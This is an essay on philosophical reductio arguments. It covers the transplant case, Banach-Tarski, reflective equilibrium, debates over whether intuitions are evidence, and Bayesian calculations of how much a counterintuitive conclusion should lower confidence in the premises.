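# Reductio arguments from intuitive premises: when to reject the conclusion, and how to test intuitions

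## What a reductio proves and what it leaves open

Reductio ad absurdum, Latin for "reduction to absurdity", is a form of argument that rejects a claim because something false or unacceptable follows from it. Greek mathematicians used it to prove theorems, Plato and Aristotle used it in philosophy, and philosophers still use it to criticise one another's theories. Many philosophical reductios start from intuitive premises, which people accept mainly because they seem true, and arrive at a counterintuitive conclusion, which seems false even to people who find the premises plausible. Anyone facing such an argument must give up a premise or accept the conclusion, and logic alone does not settle which.

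In a well-known example from *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) described a surgeon with five patients who will die today without new organs: two need a lung, two a kidney and one a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him to give up his organs, and he declines. If the surgeon operates anyway, the young man dies and the five live. Everyone Thomson had asked said that the surgeon may not operate.

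Philosophers use this transplant case against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Kamm (2024), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, describes its use against the wider family of theories on which it is always right to bring about the greater good. The argument runs:

1. It is always right to do what produces the most good.
2. Operating would produce the most good, since five people would live and one would die.
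3. So it is right for the surgeon to operate.

Critics of utilitarianism add that claim 3 is false and infer that claim 1 is false. Their inference is valid if claim 2 holds. How much it proves depends on what kind of absurdity claim 3 is.

### Contradictions, known falsehoods and claims that only seem false

In his Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Reductio ad Absurdum*, Nicholas Rescher distinguishes reductios that end in a self-contradiction, a falsehood, or something merely implausible. Logicians and mathematicians usually reserve the term for the first kind.

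The classic proof that √2 is irrational is of that strict kind. Suppose √2 equals a fraction n/m in lowest terms, so that n and m have no common divisor greater than 1. Then n² = 2m², so n² is even, and since only even numbers have even squares, n is even. So n = 2k for some integer k. Then 4k² = 2m², so m² = 2k², and m is even as well. Both n and m are therefore divisible by 2, which contradicts the supposition.

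We don't need evidence to reject a contradiction. As the logic textbook *Propositional Logic* (Milne Publishing) explains, either a sentence or its negation has to be false, so a derivation that yields both has yielded a falsehood, and valid steps never lead from truths to a falsehood. At least one premise must therefore be false. In the √2 proof, the other premises, such as the fact about even squares, have already been proved, so the false one must be the supposition that √2 is rational.

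In an everyday example, the University of Texas at Austin's *Reductio ad Absurdum* argues that the Earth cannot be flat, because if it were, people would be falling off the edges. We have excellent observational evidence that people are not falling off. But this counts against a flat Earth only if people would be falling off one, and a believer in a flat Earth can reply that nobody has yet reached an edge.

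Claim 3 in the transplant argument contains no contradiction and conflicts with no observation, but it seems false, and to most people it still seems false after they have thought about it. Philosophers call such an impression an intuition when the person has not inferred it from other beliefs. In Kind and George (2005), an exchange on the question-and-answer site AskPhilosophers, Alexander George concluded that nothing in the argument itself can stop someone from revising their beliefs and accepting the supposed absurdity.

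A valid reductio shows that certain claims cannot all be true. If premises P₁ to Pₙ together imply a conclusion C, then the set {P₁, …, Pₙ, not-C} is inconsistent, so at least one of its members is false. If C is a contradiction, not-C is a truth of logic, so at least one premise must be false. If C conflicts with an observation, anyone who keeps every premise has to dispute the observation. If C only seems false, not-C is another intuition, and it may have no better support than the premises.

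Rescher takes an example from Aristotle about Socrates' trial. The accusers charged Socrates with godlessness and also with believing in inspired beings, whose inspiration could only come from a god. Socrates pointed out that the charges conflict, but the accusers could have restored consistency by withdrawing either one. This kind of questioning shows that a speaker's commitments are jointly incoherent, and Catarina Dutilh Novaes treats it as an ancestor of the reductio in *Dialectical refutations and reductio ad absurdum* (2015).

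The transplant set consists of three claims: the principle that producing the most good is always right, the claim that operating would do so, and the judgement that operating would be wrong. A utilitarian may deny the second on the grounds that if surgeons killed patients for their organs, people would avoid hospitals, and many more might die. Kamm blocks this reply by stipulating that the killing does produce the greater good. The principle then conflicts directly with the judgement, but the case is less like any in a real hospital.

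Sometimes the false claim is an unstated premise. Thomson changed her story so that the surgeon had caused the five illnesses by carelessly handing out the wrong drug. If the five now die, the surgeon will have killed them. The plausible thesis that killing five is worse than killing one then appears to imply that the surgeon should cut up the young man, which Thomson thought plainly wrong. She could either reject the thesis or deny that it has this implication. She preferred to keep the thesis and deny the unstated premise that a ranking of acts as better or worse settles, by itself, what a person may do. If she is right, a critic who considered only the stated thesis would have rejected the wrong claim.

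### One argument, two directions

Logicians have names for the two ways of using such an argument. Modus ponens goes from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". Modus tollens goes from "if A, then B" and "not B" to "not A". In the transplant case, with the facts fixed, the two look like this:

| | Modus ponens | Modus tollens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared premise | If producing the most good is always right, the surgeon may operate. | If producing the most good is always right, the surgeon may operate. |
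| Added premise | Producing the most good is always right. | The surgeon may not operate. |
| Conclusion | The surgeon may operate. | Producing the most good is not always right. |

Both columns are valid, and the disagreement is entirely in the middle row. Philosophers say that "one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens", and Gwern Branwen's essay *One Man's Modus Ponens* collects examples. The most famous is G. E. Moore's reply to the sceptic, that he was surer he had a hand than of any premise in an argument against it.

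Two mathematical parodies by Timothy Gowers, quoted in the essay, show how similar an argument for rejecting a premise can look to an argument for accepting a strange conclusion. Gowers first supposes that every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a rational solution. Applied to x² − 2 = 0, this implies that some integer is both even and odd, and he remarks that such integers deserve further study. He then supposes that every polynomial equation has a solution of some kind. Applied to x² + 1 = 0, this implies that some number is not positive, negative or zero, and he makes the same remark. Mathematicians reject the premise in the first case because an integer that is both even and odd contradicts the definitions of those words. In the second case they accept the conclusion and call the number i, because it contradicts only the belief that all numbers behave like the familiar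 ones, which they could give up.

In the 1930s Einstein objected that quantum mechanics implied "spooky action at a distance", which he considered absurd. Alex Rosenberg, in an interview that Branwen's essay also quotes, points out that Einstein had in effect described entanglement, and that experiments decades later vindicated the theory. Einstein's derivation was still useful, because physicists learned from it what to test. No experiment of that kind is available for the surgeon case.

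### A bizarre theorem that mathematicians accept

According to the axiom of choice, for any collection of non-empty sets there is a function that picks one member from each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiom of Choice* remarks that the axiom as usually stated "appears humdrum, even self-evident". It matters when there are infinitely many sets and no rule for choosing. *A Gentle Introduction to the Axiom of Choice* (Blass and Kulshreshtha, 2025) retells Bertrand Russell's illustration, in which a rich man with infinitely many pairs of shoes can tell his butler to take the left shoe from each pair. If he has infinitely many pairs of identical socks, he has no such rule to give, but the axiom guarantees that a selection of one sock from each pair still exists.

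In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces that can be rearranged, without stretching, into two balls of the original size. Five pieces are enough. Many people who hear this conclude that the axiom must be false.

The theorem does not contradict the principle that moving a piece leaves its volume unchanged, because some of the pieces in the proof have no volume at all, not even zero. The pieces are more like infinitely intricate clouds of points than lumps cut with a knife. There would be a contradiction if every piece had a volume, since the pieces would then add up to one ball's volume before the move and two afterwards. Kurt Gödel proved in 1938 that if the other standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they remain so when choice is added, and in the 1960s Paul Cohen proved the same for the denial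 of choice. It is unusual to have such a proof that logic leaves both directions open.

Ernst Zermelo formulated the axiom of choice in 1904 to prove that every set can be well-ordered, that is, arranged so that every non-empty part of it has a first member. According to Scientific American, mathematicians in seven countries argued publicly over the proof from 1905 to 1908. The physicist Roger Penrose, quoted in *It Is Best to Accept the Banach Tarski Paradox* (Wagon, 2017), is still cautious about the axiom and counts the Banach-Tarski theorem among its "alarming consequences". Most mathematicians nonetheless work in a set theory that includes the axiom.

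One reason is that the alternative is also strange. The natural way to avoid the doubled ball is to drop the axiom and assume that every set of real numbers has a well-defined size that generalizes the length of an interval. Now sort the real numbers into groups, putting two numbers together whenever their difference is a rational number. Every number belongs to exactly one group and no group is empty, yet on this assumption there are strictly more groups than numbers. Wagon compares this to the National Football League, which has 32 teams of 53 players. Those 1,696 players could never be rearranged into more than 1,696 teams. Blass and Kulshreshtha find this result as counterintuitive as the one it replaces. Without the axiom, algebraists also can no longer prove that every vector space has a basis.

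Glazer, in *Choiceless probability paradoxes via box games*, goes further and argues that the bizarre results are no evidence against the axiom of choice. He describes a game in which infinitely many mathematicians, unable to communicate, each open some boxes and then guess the number inside a box that is still closed. It seems impossible for them to do well, but Glazer gives an explicit strategy on which at most one of them guesses wrong, and his proof does not use choice. If the intuition used against the axiom fails even without the axiom, then the axiom is not the source of the problem. A defender of the intuition could answer that Glazer's game needs one box for every set of real numbers, which is an enormous collection, whereas Banach and Tarski needed only an ordinary ball.

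Intuitions about the axiom also conflict with one another. The axiom is logically equivalent to both the well-ordering principle, which says that every set can be well-ordered, and Zorn's lemma. The mathematician Jerry Bona joked that the axiom is obviously true, the well-ordering principle is obviously false, and nobody can tell about Zorn's lemma. Anyone who shares the first two reactions has at least one mistaken intuition, however the argument over the doubled ball is resolved.

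### Biting the bullet and reflective equilibrium

To bite the bullet is to keep the premises and accept the counterintuitive conclusion. Mathematicians who accept the doubled ball do this, as does a utilitarian who agrees that the surgeon should operate. *The Philosophical Lexicon*, a collection of joke definitions edited by Daniel Dennett, names the move after the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. It defines "outsmart" as "to embrace the conclusion of one's opponent's reductio ad absurdum argument", and its example is a speaker who agrees that it was sometimes just to hang an innocent man. The move is always available, so a philosopher who made it every time would never lose an argument, but would also never learn from a reductio that a premise was false.

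People reach reflective equilibrium when they have adjusted their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. Nelson Goodman described how this works in logic. People give up a rule if it yields inferences they cannot accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to change. John Rawls named the method and applied it to ethics in 1971. He wanted people to start from considered judgements, which they make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that even the firmest of these are only "provisional fixed points", which further argument can move. Rawls also wanted people to weigh rival principles and the arguments for and against them, instead of only finding principles that fit the opinions they began with. He called this wide reflective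 equilibrium.

This method allows a person either to reject utilitarianism because of the surgeon case or to revise their view of the case because of utilitarianism, and it does not rank the two moves. According to the encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person decides what to revise case by case, based on what seems most likely to be true after due consideration. Peter Lipton gave much the same answer in Kind and George's exchange, where he said the crucial question is whether the premise or the negation of the conclusion is more plausible.

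With several premises, that becomes a question of how good the evidence is against the conclusion and how good it is for each premise. For the doubled ball, the evidence against the conclusion comes mostly from experience with solid objects, none of which can be cut into pieces without volume. The axiom is plausible in itself and has a large body of mathematics supporting it. For the surgeon, the evidence against the conclusion is a judgement that nearly everyone shares. The evidence for the principle that producing the most good is always right includes the many other cases in which saving more people does seem right. Once the story stipulates the consequences, the argument depends on that principle alone.

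## What an intuition is and whether it counts as evidence

How much the surgeon case counts against utilitarianism depends on what supports the judgement that it would be wrong for the surgeon to operate. The judgement simply seems true to most people, but philosophers disagree about whether its seeming true is evidence for it. They also disagree about what sort of mental state an intuition is, and some deny that philosophers use intuitions as evidence at all.

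The word "intuition", like "belief", can refer either to a mental state or to its content. Here the content is that the surgeon may not operate, which is a claim about surgeons and patients. The mental state is that of finding this claim true, which is a fact about the person who has the intuition. Critics of utilitarianism use the claim as a premise, and the dispute is over whether the mental state gives anyone a reason to believe it.

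### Belief, inclination or seeming

People can have an intuition while believing the opposite, which makes it hard to accept David Lewis's view that intuitions are simply opinions. The Monty Hall problem is an example. A game show host has hidden a prize behind one of three gates. You choose a gate, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty one of the other two and offers to let you switch. Your first choice was right with probability 1/3, so switching wins with probability 2/3. Many people who follow this reasoning and believe its conclusion still feel that switching can't matter. If an intuition were a belief, they would believe both that switching helps and that it doesn't.

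Perhaps, then, an intuition is an inclination to believe. Someone who has learned the right answer can still be inclined towards the wrong one, as a former smoker can still be inclined to smoke. Critics object that people have an intuition only when they consider a question, whereas they can have an inclination for years without noticing it. Defenders call this objection a "refrigerator-light fallacy". The light is on whenever we open the door, but it need not be on the rest of the time. Similarly, we are aware of an intuition whenever we examine it, but we could have it at other times without being aware of it.

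George Bealer, Elijah Chudnoff and Michael Huemer hold that an intuition is a distinct kind of mental state in which something seems true. On their view, a claim can still seem true to someone who knows it is false, just as a stick half in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Bealer adds that in the intuitions philosophers use, the claim seems to be one that could not have been false. But in *Centrality and Marginalisation*, Weatherson (2014) could find no feeling common to his judgements that no set is a member of itself, that losing a limb would make him much less happy, and that he thinks only in English.

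Nevin Climenhaga's definition avoids most of this dispute. He proposes that a person has an intuition that P when P seems true to them and this does not consciously result from inference, memory, sense experience or testimony. The choice between the accounts still matters to someone using a reductio. If intuitions are opinions, a critic who cites an intuition about the surgeon has only repeated an opinion, and a utilitarian has the opposite one. If intuitions are seemings, the critic and the utilitarian may share the intuition but disagree about what to believe, and the utilitarian then has to explain the intuition.

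### Huemer's case for trusting how things seem

According to Huemer's principle of phenomenal conservatism, if something seems true to a person, that gives them at least some justification for believing it, unless they have a defeater. A defeater is a reason to think the claim false or to distrust the seeming. If a wall looks red to me, I have some justification for believing it is red. I lose that justification if the decorator tells me the wall is white, or if I notice a red lamp shining on it. Huemer applies the principle to perception, memory and intuition alike.

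He also argues that anyone who rejects the principle defeats their own position:

1. Apart from special cases such as wishful thinking, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them.
2. A belief is justified only if the thing it is based on can justify it.
3. So if seemings cannot justify beliefs, these beliefs are all unjustified.
4. A critic's belief that phenomenal conservatism is false is one of them.

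The critic's belief would therefore be unjustified if it were true. This argument works against someone who thinks seemings never justify anything, but a critic can reject phenomenal conservatism without holding that view. They might hold that only seemings from a reliable process can justify beliefs, and that the seemings behind their own criticism come from such a process. Huemer would then have to show why a seeming is enough by itself to justify a belief.

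The main objection to phenomenal conservatism is that it grants justification too easily. Peter Markie imagined two prospectors looking at the same gold nugget. It seems to be gold to one because he has learned to recognise gold, and to the other because he badly wants to find some. If the second man doesn't know that his desire is affecting what he sees, he has no defeater, so the principle gives him the same initial justification as the expert. A moral intuition produced by prejudice could be justified in the same way. Huemer can reply that it would be odd for the second man to doubt what he seems to see when he knows of no reason to, and that he will have a defeater once he learns about his wishful thinking. This is a reasonable account of what he should believe for now, but it also shows that such justification may have little bearing on whether the belief is true.

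In the transplant argument, the utilitarian principle seems true to some people, and so does the judgement about the surgeon. Phenomenal conservatism therefore gives both some initial justification, and each is a potential defeater for the other. A utilitarian who accepts phenomenal conservatism can't dismiss the judgement as unproven, but may still argue that it is weaker than the principle.

### Cummins's demand for calibration

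Even if we may trust an intuition until we have reason to doubt it, we might want to know how often intuitions are right. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, compared intuitions with telescopes. An astronomer can check a telescope by pointing it at a distant mountain and then going to see whether the mountain looks the same up close. To check intuitions about justice in this way, we would need to know independently which acts are just, and if we knew that, we would not need the intuitions. Cummins concluded that philosophical intuition is useless as a source of knowledge because it "can be calibrated only when it is not needed".

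*Biting the bullet* (Herok, 2023) discusses a coin toss on which people would either lose $100 or win $150. Most people refuse it, although they would gain $25 on average. Psychologists attribute the refusal to a bias against losses. But to call it a mistake, they need a standard of rational choice, and they take it from expected utility theory, under which the rational choice is the option whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Similarly, a utilitarian who calls the intuition about the surgeon a mistake because following it leads to four more deaths has already assumed utilitarianism.

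It is similarly puzzling how an intuition could be evidence at all. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux, in *If Intuitions Must Be Evidential then Philosophy is in Big Trouble*, find it hard to see how introspecting a mental state could reveal anything about abstract or merely possible things. Some philosophers have concluded that philosophy must be about concepts or something else in the mind. Intuitions would then be relevant evidence, but the transplant argument would support conclusions only about our concept of wrongness, and many philosophers want to know which acts are wrong.

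One reply to Cummins is that his demand for independent calibration would rule out far more than intuition. We can check the telescope against eyesight by walking to the mountain, but we can check eyesight only with more eyesight or another sense, and we cannot check memory without remembering the results. If we could trust only sources that had been independently calibrated, we could trust nothing. A supporter of Cummins can answer that the senses at least check one another and lead to predictions that come true. Cummins allows that scientists' confidence in a theory and their confidence in the observations behind it depend on each other. He thinks verified predictions matter because they seem to show that the theory has captured a real pattern in the observations. Moral philosophers have no obvious equivalent to these predictions.

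Another reply is that people do calibrate some intuitions. A chess grandmaster's sense that White is winning, unlike a beginner's, has been shaped by thousands of results. Weatherson retells the story of a fire commander who, without knowing why, shouted at his team to leave a burning house. The floor collapsed almost immediately, and he realised only then that the fire had been strangely quiet and his ears strangely hot. Weatherson thinks that many intuitions are fast, learned skills of this kind, and reliable enough to serve as an independent check on theories. We can also test the Monty Hall intuition by playing the game many times, and it fails. But when someone judges the surgeon, no result follows that would test the judgement, so the commander's success is weak evidence that moral judgements are reliable.

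If Cummins is right, critics of utilitarianism lose their evidence from the surgeon case, but a utilitarian who accepts the general principle only because it seems true also loses the evidence for that principle. Intuition would then not help us choose which of the three claims to reject. A utilitarian who uses the calibration objection against the surgeon case therefore needs some other support for the principle.

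### Do philosophers use intuitions as evidence?

Some philosophers think the debate over whether intuitions count as evidence rests on a mistake, because philosophers don't actually use them as evidence. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2019) explains this complaint with an imaginary man called Smith, who seems to act wrongly although he brings about the best outcome. According to these critics, the fact that Smith acted wrongly counts against the view that morality requires the best outcome, and nobody needs to mention having an intuition about him. The post rejects the critics' position.

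In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Cappelen complains that hardly anyone has checked whether philosophers rely on intuitions when they discuss thought experiments. He therefore read some of the best-known thought experiments closely, looking for judgements that have a special feel, that justify others but need no justification themselves, or that are based solely on understanding a concept. He reports finding no evidence of any of them.

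In his view, readers of thought experiments mostly rely on tacit knowledge, which they have never put into words. You know that more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, even if you have never considered the question. Saul Kripke described a man who knows only that Richard Feynman is "a physicist or something" but can still use the name to refer to Feynman. English speakers can see that Kripke is right because they know so much about how people use names, even if they would struggle to explain why. In the same way, readers of the transplant case may be drawing on what they know about consent and doctors' duties.

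Max Deutsch adds that philosophers usually give arguments for their judgements about cases. In one of Thomson's stories, a city mayor invited a convalescent to picnic on a disused trolley track and promised that no trolley would ever run there. A runaway trolley is now about to kill five people, and only the mayor can divert it, which would send it onto the convalescent. To Thomson's surprise, her friends thought it would be permissible for him to divert it. She kept her own view, and instead of counting how many people agreed with her, she asked whether breaking the promise would infringe a right serious enough to make the diversion wrong.

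Weatherson agrees with Cappelen about most of this, but thinks that quick judgements still have a role, in philosophy and elsewhere. If an economist claimed that English men had a higher standard of living in 1915 than in 1935, we could fairly reply that this is intuitively wrong, because so many of them were in the trenches then. Cappelen answers that philosophers have no rule that readers should respond quickly, and that Thomson and Kripke thought carefully about their cases and expected their readers to do the same. That is true, but a claim can still seem true after careful thought, and most people couldn't fully state the tacit knowledge behind their judgement. For them, the claim still seeming true may be the best available sign that there are good reasons for it.

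Climenhaga argues that philosophers do use intuitions as evidence, because this best explains three things about their behaviour. They tend to believe what they find intuitive. When an intuition conflicts with their theory, they try to explain how people could have it if it is false. And they reject a theory more confidently when they have several counterexamples of different kinds. Since a single real counterexample refutes a universal principle, this extra confidence would be puzzling unless each judgement about a case might be mistaken. If three judgements each have a 1 in 5 chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in 125. Using different kinds of cases helps because the judgements are then less likely to share an error.

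This is good evidence that philosophers treat such judgements as fallible, but Deutsch could say the same, since the reasons behind a judgement can also be mistaken. Andow (2021), in *If Philosophers Aren't Using Intuitions as Evidence, What Are They Doing?*, lists other ways philosophers seem to use intuitions as evidence, including building debates around three attractive claims that cannot all be true. He argues that they could instead be doing these things to explain a position, for instance by showing why anyone would find the problem interesting. He argues only that this explanation is available, not that it is the best one.

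Whether intuitions are evidence affects what each side of a reductio has to defend. If Deutsch and Cappelen are right, a critic of utilitarianism should say why it would be wrong for the surgeon to operate, perhaps because the young man has a right not to be killed, and a utilitarian should answer that reason. If intuitions are evidence, the critic may keep some confidence in the judgement even after every reason offered for it has failed.

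### Herok's argument from counterintuitive conclusions

Herok supports the critics with a different observation. Philosophers often defend conclusions that almost everyone finds counterintuitive, which would be strange if they treated intuitions as evidence. The obvious reply is that evidence can be outweighed. Linguists treat native speakers' impressions as evidence of what is grammatical, but they still accept "The car the man the dog bit drove crashed". The sentence sounds wrong because it is hard to process: the dog bit the man, who drove the car, which crashed. Herok accepts that this reply defeats the simplest version of his argument. A stronger version has three premises:

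1. If ethicists used a claim's intuitiveness as evidence for it, they would treat a conclusion's counterintuitiveness as evidence against it.
2. Ethicists regularly defend counterintuitive conclusions.
3. When they do, they do not treat the contrary intuition as evidence that they must outweigh or discredit.
4. So ethicists do not use intuitiveness as evidence.

Premise 1 is plausible but has exceptions. Someone might trust intuitions about general principles but not about particular cases, or trust only the intuitions of experts. Such a person could consistently use one intuition as evidence and ignore another. These are two of eight ways Herok considers to reconcile relying on some intuitions with dismissing others. Others include setting aside biased intuitions and giving some up to reach reflective equilibrium.

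Premise 2 is hardly in doubt. Herok's case studies are Michael Tooley's defence of infanticide, John Taurek's denial that the number of people saved matters in itself, and David Benatar's claim that coming into existence is always a harm. Herok does not measure how common such conclusions are, and these three may be famous partly because they are surprising, but the premise doesn't require them to be typical.

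The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Benatar starts from an asymmetry: the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If we denied this, he argues, we might have to accept a duty to create happy people for their own sake, or regret that so much of the universe is uninhabited for the sake of the people who could have lived there. He seems to be sacrificing one intuition to save several others. But he also writes that wide acceptance of his starting points is no reason to think them true. On Herok's reading, Benatar uses them because his readers already accept them, for whatever reasons. This is a good reading, but being widely accepted is different from seeming true, and a writer can deny that wide acceptance is evidence while still relying on what seems true.

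Other cases fit premise 3 less well. Timothy Williamson describes metaphysicians who deny that mountains exist. They may admit that this is counterintuitive but argue that we should accept it for the sake of a simpler and more coherent theory. They then seem to be weighing an intuition against other evidence. Herok replies that they may only be reconsidering what everyone in the debate takes for granted. He also examines a dialogue by Huemer in which a meat-eater objects that a conclusion so extreme must come from a faulty argument. The vegan explains where such intuitions come from and why they mislead. Herok takes the exchange to show that Huemer rejects the meat-eater's method, but the vegan has offered a defeater, which is what phenomenal conservatism requires for setting an intuition aside.

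The argument also concerns only the public justifications philosophers offer one another. Herok allows that philosophers may use intuitions to decide where to look for reasons. A detective may suspect someone without knowing why, and her suspicion may lead her to fingerprints, but she cannot present the suspicion to a court. Even if Herok is right about published ethics, a person privately wondering whether to accept a reductio is in the detective's position. They may reasonably take a strong intuition against the conclusion as a sign that a premise is false, even before they know which one.

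### Predicting a fact and endorsing a norm

In demanding calibration, Cummins assumes that an intuition is meant to indicate something else. Many are. Someone who says "my gut tells me not to trust him" is predicting how a person will behave, and we can ask how often such predictions come true. Human intuitions about physics developed around medium-sized objects and poorly predict how subatomic particles behave. Quantum superposition, for example, seems impossible to many people.

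Other intuitions express how compelling someone finds a norm. According to the Pareto principle, if one option is better than another for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall. A person who calls this intuitive may mean that they accept it as a standard and don't think it needs a deeper justification. If so, they aren't predicting anything, and it would be odd to object that they have no track record of judging such principles correctly. An opponent could still show them that the principle conflicts with something else they accept, or describe a case that makes them want to give it up.

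A statement of intuition can express a prediction or a commitment. Someone who says it seems wrong for the surgeon to operate might be predicting that there is a morally important difference, which they can't yet identify, between this killing and other ways of saving five people. They might be rejecting the killing as a basic commitment, whether or not such a difference exists. Or they might mean that they expect this judgement to be among the views they keep in reflective equilibrium, which is a prediction about their own future opinions. Some predictions of this last kind can be checked. For example, someone who expects to accept the Pareto principle in particular cases can look at many cases and see whether they do. Intuitions about one's own considered views therefore avoid part of Cummins's objection.

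Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes, hold that an intuition about a norm is also meant to indicate one of those facts, so they again face the question of whether intuitions are reliable. An anti-realist can avoid that question, but if the judgement about the surgeon only expresses a commitment, it gives a utilitarian who doesn't share that commitment no evidence of a mistake. The reductio can still persuade someone who finds both the principle and the judgement compelling.

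## How much a counterintuitive conclusion should lower trust in the premises

Someone who finds an argument's premises compelling and its conclusion absurd can have partial confidence in each premise rather than fully believe or reject it. They can be 90% sure of one premise and 70% sure of another, and the absurd conclusion can make them less sure of both. Probability theory limits which combinations of confidence are consistent. If we can estimate how reliable the intuition against the conclusion is, we can also calculate how much it should lower confidence in the premises.

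### Adams's rule

The improbability of a claim is 1 minus its probability. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied how improbability passes from premises to conclusions, and his central rule is that the improbability of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the improbabilities of its premises. If premises P₁ to Pₙ entail C, and u stands for improbability, then

u(C) ≤ u(P₁) + … + u(Pₙ).

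The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the first proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966. The proof starts from the fact that a claim cannot be more probable than something it entails, so C is at least as probable as the premises taken together. The chance that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false, so C's chance of being false is also at most that sum.

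*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington 1995) illustrates this with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, which represent the probabilities of two premises. Their combined length is 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7 to fit lengthwise in the box. The overlap represents the probability that both premises are true.

With three premises at 0.9, the improbabilities add up to 0.3, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.7. Anyone who gives it 0.1 is inconsistent and has to revise something. If they keep the 0.1, the premises' improbabilities must add up to at least 0.9, so they could lower all three premises to 0.7, or keep two at 0.9 and lower the third to 0.3. The rule also allows them to keep all three premises at 0.9 and raise the conclusion to 0.7.

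The figure of 0.7 is a worst case, in which no two premises are ever false together and the conclusion is false whenever a premise is. If the premises are independent, so that the truth or falsity of one doesn't change the probability of the others, the chance that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. The difference is small here, but it can be large in arguments with many premises. Adams and Levine point out in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* that independence is itself an assumption about the world, and that some arguments that look purely deductive justify their conclusions only by relying on it.

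### Treating the intuition as evidence

We can work out how much to lower our trust in the premises by treating the conclusion's apparent falsity as evidence. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo compares moral intuitions with medical tests. A doctor thinks a patient has a 0.2 chance of having a disease. The test comes back positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it, so a positive result is three times as probable if the patient has the disease. This ratio of 3 is called the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the original odds by it raises them from 1:4 to 3:4, which is a probability of 0.43.

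The intuition that a conclusion is false is like a positive result on a test for falsehood. Its likelihood ratio is the probability that the conclusion would seem false if it were false, divided by the probability that it would seem false if it were true.

Suppose three independent premises, each with a probability of 0.9, entail a conclusion C. If any premise fails, C still has a 0.1 chance of being true for some other reason. Before we consider how C seems, the chance that all the premises hold is 0.729, and the chance of C is 0.729 + 0.271 × 0.1, or 0.76. Suppose also that C would seem false with probability 0.9 if it were false. The result then depends on how likely C would be to seem false if it were true:

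| Chance that C seems false if it is true | Likelihood ratio | All three premises hold | C is true | Each premise is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 0.03 | 30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

In the middle row, the chance that all the premises hold and C seems false is 0.729 × 0.3, or 0.219. If some premise fails, C seems false with probability 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.84, so the chance that a premise fails and C seems false is 0.271 × 0.84, or 0.228. Given that C seems false, the chance that all the premises hold is therefore 0.219 / (0.219 + 0.228), or 0.49.

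In the top row, C would seem false whether or not it was false, so its seeming false is no evidence against it. This row applies when an explanation of an intuition shows that people would have it whether or not it was correct. In the bottom row, the argument almost certainly has a false premise, but each premise on its own is still more likely true than false. Someone can then reasonably reject the argument without being able to say which premise is wrong.

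The person who gave C a probability of 0.1 could now defend that number, but only if the intuition against C is about 28 times as probable if C is false as if C is true. That is the ratio needed to lower C from 0.76 to 0.1. Most of the argument would then be about whether true conclusions of this kind seem false so rarely. Yeo's calculations show why it matters so much how often an intuition occurs when it is wrong. In one example, people would have an intuition in favour of a moral claim with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false, so the intuition raises the claim's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. Lowering the first number to 0.5 would leave the claim at 0.83, while raising the second to 0.5 instead would leave it at 0.64.

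### Which premise absorbs the doubt

Premises are rarely equally secure. If three premises have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.7, and everything else stays the same, the chance that all three hold starts at 0.66.

| | Before | Likelihood ratio 3 | Likelihood ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First premise | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second premise | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Third premise | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
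| All three hold | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

The intuition against C lowers trust mostly in the third premise. In this model, how C seems depends on whether any premise is false, not on which one, so the intuition multiplies each premise's probability of being false by the same factor. With a likelihood ratio of 30, that factor is about 2.7. A probability of 0.01 rises only to 0.03, but a probability of 0.3 rises to 0.82.

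The least certain premise should not always lose the most trust, but it did in a case from astronomy that Dorling (1982) studied in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*. Laplace thought he had shown that Newton's theory explained why the moon was gradually speeding up, but his mathematics contained an error. Once it was corrected, the observations conflicted with Newton's theory combined with the assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too weak to matter. Dorling estimates that astronomers had given the theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. On his calculation, the conflict should have lowered the theory's probability only to 0.897 and the assumption's to almost zero, which fits how they reacted.

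The assumption would have lost much more probability than the theory even if it had started as the more probable of the two. When Dorling swaps the starting numbers, the theory's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.56 and the assumption's from 0.9 to 0.07. Giving up the assumption helped explain the speeding-up, but giving up Newton's theory would not have, because almost none of its serious rivals could explain it either.

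The same can happen with a counterintuitive conclusion. Consider an argument that people should give away most of their income, where the premise with probability 0.7 is an estimate of how many lives a donation saves. If the estimate is somewhat off, the conclusion is probably still true. Suppose its probability is 0.95 when only the estimate is wrong, but 0.1 when either of the other premises is wrong. With a likelihood ratio of 30 against the conclusion, the probability that the estimate is right falls only from 0.70 to 0.60, while the probability of the second premise falls from 0.95 to 0.54. So we should ask how likely each premise is to be false, and whether the conclusion would probably still be true without it.

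### Why long arguments are more exposed

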